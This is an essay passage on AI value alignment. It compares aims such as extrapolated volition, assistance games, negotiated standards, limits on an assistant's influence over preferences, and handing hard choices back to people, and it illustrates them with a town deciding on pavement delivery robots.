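In these cases, a system needs to recognise that a decision will be hard to undo or that its own behaviour could change the outcome, but it does not need to predict which preference will emerge. A twenty-year contract, for example, is hard to undo whatever people come to think of it. Once the system has recognised such a case, it needs something to aim at other than what people currently want.

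### What people would want after reflection

A system could aim at what people would want if they were better informed and had thought for longer. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky used "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

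In "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should first work out what humanity as a whole would wish if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they want to be, and had grown up further together. It would then act where those wishes agree. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of people might block a weak, confused one held by 60%, because agreement is not decided by majority vote.

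The best argument for this is that people's present values probably contain mistakes. Yudkowsky pointed out that many living Americans could remember racial segregation on buses, and asked which of today's ordinary practices will horrify later generations. A system that had learned and served the values of a segregated society would have helped preserve segregation. Designers who instead wrote their moral principles into a system would risk preserving their own mistakes.

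Yudkowsky also saw that extrapolation might not give a single answer. He used "spread" for cases where what someone would want is random or too hard to predict, and "muddle" for cases where they contradict themselves, like a person who would reject a banana if offered one and complain if not. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. All three are reasons for the system to do less, and they weaken the case for making something happen more than the case for preventing it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves will treasure cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone destroying the existing supply. Yudkowsky had second thoughts about some of these rules before he finished the essay, but he was clear that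 where humanity's future depends on decisions it has not yet made, the system should "leave options open, waiting for our decision".

The proposal therefore allows for unpredictability, but it may leave the system with little to act on. Suppose the system simulates a thousand ways a town might think over a new issue, and the town ends up in favour in 620 of them. As with Pólya's urn, more simulations would measure the 62% more exactly without showing that the town really wants one thing or the other.

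The 62% also depends on how the simulated reflection works. If the residents heard the arguments in another order, or thought alone before talking to one another, the figure might be 35%. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) discussed this kind of indeterminacy as a problem for the broader ethical view that you should value whatever an idealised version of you would value. Different ways of idealising a person may lead to different values, and it is hard to say which way is right without relying on the values that were supposed to need improving. Carlsmith had been inclined to accept the view, but concluded that it cannot supply an authoritative standard of value unless some strong empirical assumptions hold.

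The most important of these is presumably that reasonable methods of reflection converge. Yudkowsky thought different starting definitions of volition might each settle on their own stable end point or all reach essentially the same one, and he hoped the system could compare the end points to see whether one was obviously best. Nobody knows whether they would converge. The reversals in Macy's survey are weak evidence of what years of reflection would do, because people answered quickly and without discussion.

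Yudkowsky did not want people to treat one another this way. He thought that someone helping a friend should not go beyond conclusions the friend would readily accept, because people are bad at extrapolating and too eager to interfere in others' lives for their own good.

### Staying uncertain and asking

A less ambitious system could keep track of how little it knows about what people want and ask them. Stuart Russell and colleagues developed this idea as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, also called an assistance game. In the draft *Aligning AI with Human Values*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2025) explains that the machine starts out uncertain about what the person wants and becomes less so through questions and other interaction.

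Suppose an assistant is ordering Maria's lunch. The right dish is worth 10 points to her, the wrong one is worth −10, and being asked which she wants annoys her enough to subtract 1 point. If the assistant is 60% sure that she wants soup, ordering soup without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average, while asking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9. It should order without asking only if it is more than 95% sure. Uncertainty also gives the assistant a reason to accept correction, because an objection from Maria is evidence about what she wants.

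But the calculation assumes that she has a preference to report. Suppose the assistant begins with no idea whether she would prefer the fermented bean stew or the curry, and assumes that each of her answers has an independent 80% chance of matching her true preference. If she picks the stew three times in a row, the assistant will be 98% sure that she prefers it. If she has never tasted the stew and ticks whatever the form lists first, the assistant has become confident about a preference that does not exist. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues more generally that evidence can reduce uncertainty about a well-defined quantity but cannot resolve uncertainty about an ill-defined one.

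A better assistant would consider the possibility that she has no preference yet, and would reverse the list instead of asking a fourth time. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses another improvement, which is to assume that people are still finding out what they like. This assumption suits the stew, since tasting it may settle the matter. It fits less well when someone takes up a new way of life and comes to care about different things. Their later preferences need not be better informed than their earlier ones, so the system cannot assume that they have discovered a preference they had all along.

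Chang also argues that the machine will at some point treat its learning as complete, whether or not it has learned the right thing. It is also unclear to Chang how anyone could teach it all the unstated limits on a request. For example, someone who asks to go to the shop does not usually mean every day.

### Agreeing on how a system should behave

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a system should aim to meet standards suited to its role in society, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should behave as a good assistant would. The researchers treat preferences as useful evidence about what matters to people, but not as the target, because people construct preferences from their values and reasons.

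They suggest that an assistant should not presume to know what someone wants, or assume that a preference in one situation carries over to another. When a choice is hard, it should help the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It should let people change their values without manipulating them, and it may refuse a request to harm others.

The main advantage of such standards is that a system can follow them before anyone knows what people will come to want. Developers already use similar standards. They usually ask annotators to judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, even though researchers describe the results as human preferences.

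Standards can also protect people whom a simple count of preferences would ignore. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a survey in which most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that generates copyrighted stories. Adding up the answers would favour the chatbot, but the same users might accept a rule that gives copyright holders a veto if they also considered what was fair.

People may fail to agree on the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that some disagreements do little harm, because many systems mainly affect their users, so different groups can use different ones. They also expect people to agree more easily on a few principles than on a ranking of every possible outcome. Where no actual agreement exists, they suggest following the norms people would agree to if they negotiated. This suggestion has the same problem as extrapolation, since the result of an imagined negotiation may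 depend on who makes the first offer.

Even a good standard is of limited use if nobody can check whether a system meets it. An assistant that must not manipulate anyone could still influence people by choosing which facts to mention first, and its users might never notice. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that misalignment can come from a badly specified goal, from people's inability to see what a system is doing, or from conflicts between the people it affects. Fixing one of these does not fix the others. LaCroix therefore treats alignment as a continuing task for institutions, which have to decide whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs.

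Kanwal and Tran try to make limits on influence precise enough to measure. They propose that a system should not set people's short-term wants against their deeper commitments, and should leave them with a course of events they still endorse afterwards. It should not add to the factual errors on which their preferences rest. When it is unsure what people want, it should preserve their ability to shape their own future. It should also stay within a budget for how far it moves their preferences. To calculate this, they compare preferences at time t, written θₜ, with what they would have been under some baseline:

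Δ(t) = distance between the average θₜ with the system and the average θₜ under the baseline

The gaps must not add up to more than a budget B, and no single gap may exceed a limit δ. Suppose support for a proposal would have stayed at 50% without an assistant, but rises to 52%, 55% and 57% over three months in which people use one. The gaps of 2, 5 and 7 points add up to 14, so a budget of 10 would rule out the assistant's behaviour. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, though as written it limits the size of the gap at any moment.

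They argue for a budget on the grounds that influence is normal and unavoidable. A budget allows some influence, and can be stricter for systems that people use constantly than for those with a small, brief effect.

The hardest part is choosing the baseline. For many systems it might be minimal intervention, but for a teaching program it might be a human tutor. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that choosing the baseline and the limits involves value judgements. For example, a baseline of no intervention would protect preferences that come from addiction or discrimination.

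Their formula can also miss influence when outcomes are path-dependent, because it compares averages over all the ways events could go. Suppose support would always end near 50% without the assistant, but with it would end at 80% or 20%, with equal probability, depending on who happens to use it first. The average is 50% in both cases, so the measured influence is zero, even though the assistant has made an evenly divided town one-sided. Designers could avoid this by comparing the full distribution of outcomes, but they would need many similar towns to estimate it.

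A budget restrains a system that may still have a reason to influence people, and removing that reason might be safer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that if an assistant adds up its scores across situations, it can gain by persuading people to give it easier instructions. They discuss an assistant that ranks outcomes within each sequence of situations but treats different sequences as incomparable, so it has no reliable tendency to steer people from one sequence to another. It is still unclear how to build such an assistant on a large scale.

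### Choices that people have to make themselves

Sometimes people know the facts, have thought carefully and still find neither option better. Chang argues that more information will not always help them. She gives the example of choosing between a jasmine green tea and a rooibos. Suppose Maria has tasted both and thinks that neither tastes better. If they were equally good, any small improvement to the jasmine would make it better than the rooibos. But she may find that a slightly improved jasmine is still no better, because the two teas are so different. Chang calls such options "on a par", meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good.

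In Chang's view, people can settle a hard choice by committing to one option, and the commitment gives them a reason they did not have before. They can also drift into an option, choosing it without committing to it. Current AI systems cannot represent hard choices because they treat every comparison as a win for one side or a tie. Chang wants them to be able to report a hard choice and let people decide.

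Chang describes a hiring program that compares two candidates. Arun is more productive, while Bing is more creative and better in a team, and the program reports that they are on a par. If the hiring committee commits to productivity, the program gives productivity just enough extra weight to put Arun ahead, and uses the new weight for later candidates. Its advice is therefore path-dependent, since the cases it flags as hard depend on which cases came earlier and what people decided. She thinks this is right, because human values develop through such decisions.

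On this account, a program that could predict the committee's commitment with certainty would still be wrong to act on the prediction, because productivity has no extra weight until the committee makes the commitment. Yudkowsky had come close to this idea. He doubted that there was a single moral theory for everyone to discover, and expected people to find the answer "the hard way, by making the decision".

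Chang also suspects that researchers sometimes mistake hard choices for noise. If two courts place similar children with different kinds of foster family, one court may have made a mistake, or the families may have been on a par. Some inconsistent ratings could also have either explanation. But behaviour alone would rarely show which is right, since someone who picks each of two teas half the time could be indifferent, careless or facing a hard choice.

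Others attribute hard choices to missing information or to vague words such as "best". Chang replies that people may settle a merely vague question arbitrarily, but nobody should toss a coin over where a child will live. She accepts that a system following her approach will be slow and never fully autonomous, because it keeps returning decisions to people. Research on social influence shows another difficulty. A committee may appear to commit to productivity when its first speaker mentioned it and the others merely went along, and the program would receive the same message as if the commitment were real.

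### Advising a town

Suppose that a company offers a town a fleet of delivery robots that would travel on the pavements, and few residents have ever thought about the subject. The council can sign a 20-year licence now or pay more for a one-year trial. It asks for advice from an AI assistant that residents can also use. What the assistant does depends on its aim:

| Aim | What the assistant would do |
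|---|---|
| What people would want after reflection | Estimate what residents would think if they learned more and talked it over. Warn the council of anything nearly all of them would regret, such as robots blocking wheelchairs, and leave open whatever they might decide either way. |
| Staying uncertain and asking | Survey residents privately, vary the wording and order of the questions, and ask again once people have seen the robots. |
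| Standards for its role | Give everyone the same account of the costs and benefits, admit what nobody knows, and refuse to campaign for either side. |
| Limits on influence | Compare the opinions of residents who use it with those of similar residents who do not, and change its behaviour if the gap becomes too large. |
| Handing back hard choices | Report that the robots would help housebound people but crowd the pavements, that neither consideration clearly outweighs the other, and that the town has to decide. |

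The reflection row stretches Yudkowsky's proposal, which he intended for humanity as a whole and a far more powerful machine. The aims can be combined, and most of them favour the trial. To see why, suppose it is equally likely that residents will come to value the robots at £10 a year each or to dislike them by the same amount. On average, the licence is then worth nothing, and so is the first year of a trial. After that year, however, the council can remove the robots if residents dislike them. Half the time, residents like them and each gains £10 a year for the remaining 19 years, so the trial is worth £95 per resident on average, less whatever extra it costs. The calculation does not require a forecast of which way opinion will go.

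The trial depends on the town still being free to choose after a year. If shops have closed their counters by then, going back will be expensive. Residents may also come to approve of the robots because they have got used to them, so the trial would produce some of the approval it was supposed to measure. The council could run the trial in half the town and compare the two halves. That would show how much opinion had changed, but not whether the change was an improvement.

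The aims can also conflict. Suppose many residents wrongly believe that one of these robots injured a child in another town, and suppose correcting the mistake would raise support by 15 points. A good assistant would correct it, and Kanwal and Tran's rule about factual errors allows this, but their budget for influence might not. The designers could avoid the conflict by choosing a baseline in which residents already know the facts. They would then have to decide which beliefs count as errors, which is easy for a reported injury but harder for a forecast of how many jobs the robots will replace.

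If residents are evenly split after the trial, an assistant built to reduce its uncertainty might keep asking them, while one built on Chang's ideas might tell the council that another survey won't help. If the town then commits to keeping its pavements for people on foot, the assistant will give that goal more weight when someone proposes electric scooters. Chang's approach also allows the town to sign the 20-year licence at once, provided it is really committed to the decision.

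None of the five aims determines whom the assistant should serve. LaCroix points out that a system can work well and transparently and still be misaligned if it pursues one group's goals at the expense of another's. An assistant supplied by the robot company might carefully consult customers but never the wheelchair users who share the pavement.

### Can anyone specify human values?

Some sceptics deny that there is a fixed set of human values for a system to learn. Spizzirri argues that developers cannot reliably align an AI by having it optimise towards any formal description of values, whether a reward model, a list of principles or an estimate of what one person wants. He calls this obstacle the specification trap and attributes it to three philosophical problems.

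David Hume observed that facts alone do not establish what anyone ought to do, so records of people's choices cannot show which choices were right. Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty and equality often conflict and have no common scale. If so, no utility function can represent them completely. A description of values also goes out of date because the system itself changes the world. Spizzirri gives the example of an assistant that must get its users' consent before taking important actions. If users grow attached to it, they may approve things they would otherwise have refused. The assistant still obtains consent as its designers defined it, but the definition no longer protects people as the designers intended.

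Spizzirri thinks the usual remedies undermine one another. Learning from more data works only if the data converge, and conflicting values prevent that. Weighting the values requires a justification for the weights, which data about choices cannot provide. Both remedies also need concepts with stable meanings. Regularly retraining the system only produces "a moving trap", and rules for resolving conflicts between values are themselves values that people dispute.

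These difficulties are real, but they do not show that the task is impossible, since people face all three when they help one another. A nurse learns what patients want from what they say and do, balances comfort against honesty, and works with ideas about consent that change over a career. Nurses sometimes get this wrong, but they still help. Spizzirri would answer that a person can respond to moral reasons, whereas a system trained on a description of values only imitates this and may stop doing so when conditions change. That is partly a claim about what happens inside such systems, which philosophy alone cannot settle.

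His conclusion is also narrower than the word "trap" suggests. He accepts that current methods make systems more helpful and less harmful, and argues only that these methods have a limit, which matters most for very capable systems acting on their own. He proposes instead letting a system develop values through interaction, much as children do. He concedes that someone would still have to specify the training environment and the criteria for success, and that the resulting values might differ from people's.

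Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, starts from a similar doubt but is more optimistic. He had argued that behaviour alone cannot reveal the preferences of someone who may be irrational, even if one favours the simplest explanation. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, he illustrates this with Alice, a poker player who calls Bob's bet. She may want money and expect to win, or she may want Bob and expect to lose to him. Watching how she reacts when Bob flirts with her would not settle the question for certain, because an agent could in theory want love and still behave, in every situation, exactly like someone who wants money.

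Nobody takes that possibility seriously, because human beings are not like that. People mostly agree about when someone is angry and that being drunk impairs judgement, and they rely on many such assumptions to work out what others want. Armstrong therefore describes value learning as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". A system could learn the assumptions people already share, so it would not need to derive them from first principles.

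In the comments on the post, a critic objected that learning these assumptions is no easier than learning the preferences. Armstrong agreed, but thought both were possible. He suggested studying how people picture a situation and which outcomes they label as better or worse. The critic doubted neuroscience could do this within ten years, but still considered it the most promising approach to value learning.

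Armstrong's reply works best when a person has a preference that their behaviour does not make clear, as Alice does. If the town's residents have not made up their minds about delivery robots, no assumption about human psychology will show which side they are on. Such an assumption might still help a system recognise that they are undecided, just as a friend can sometimes tell a firm opinion from a polite answer.
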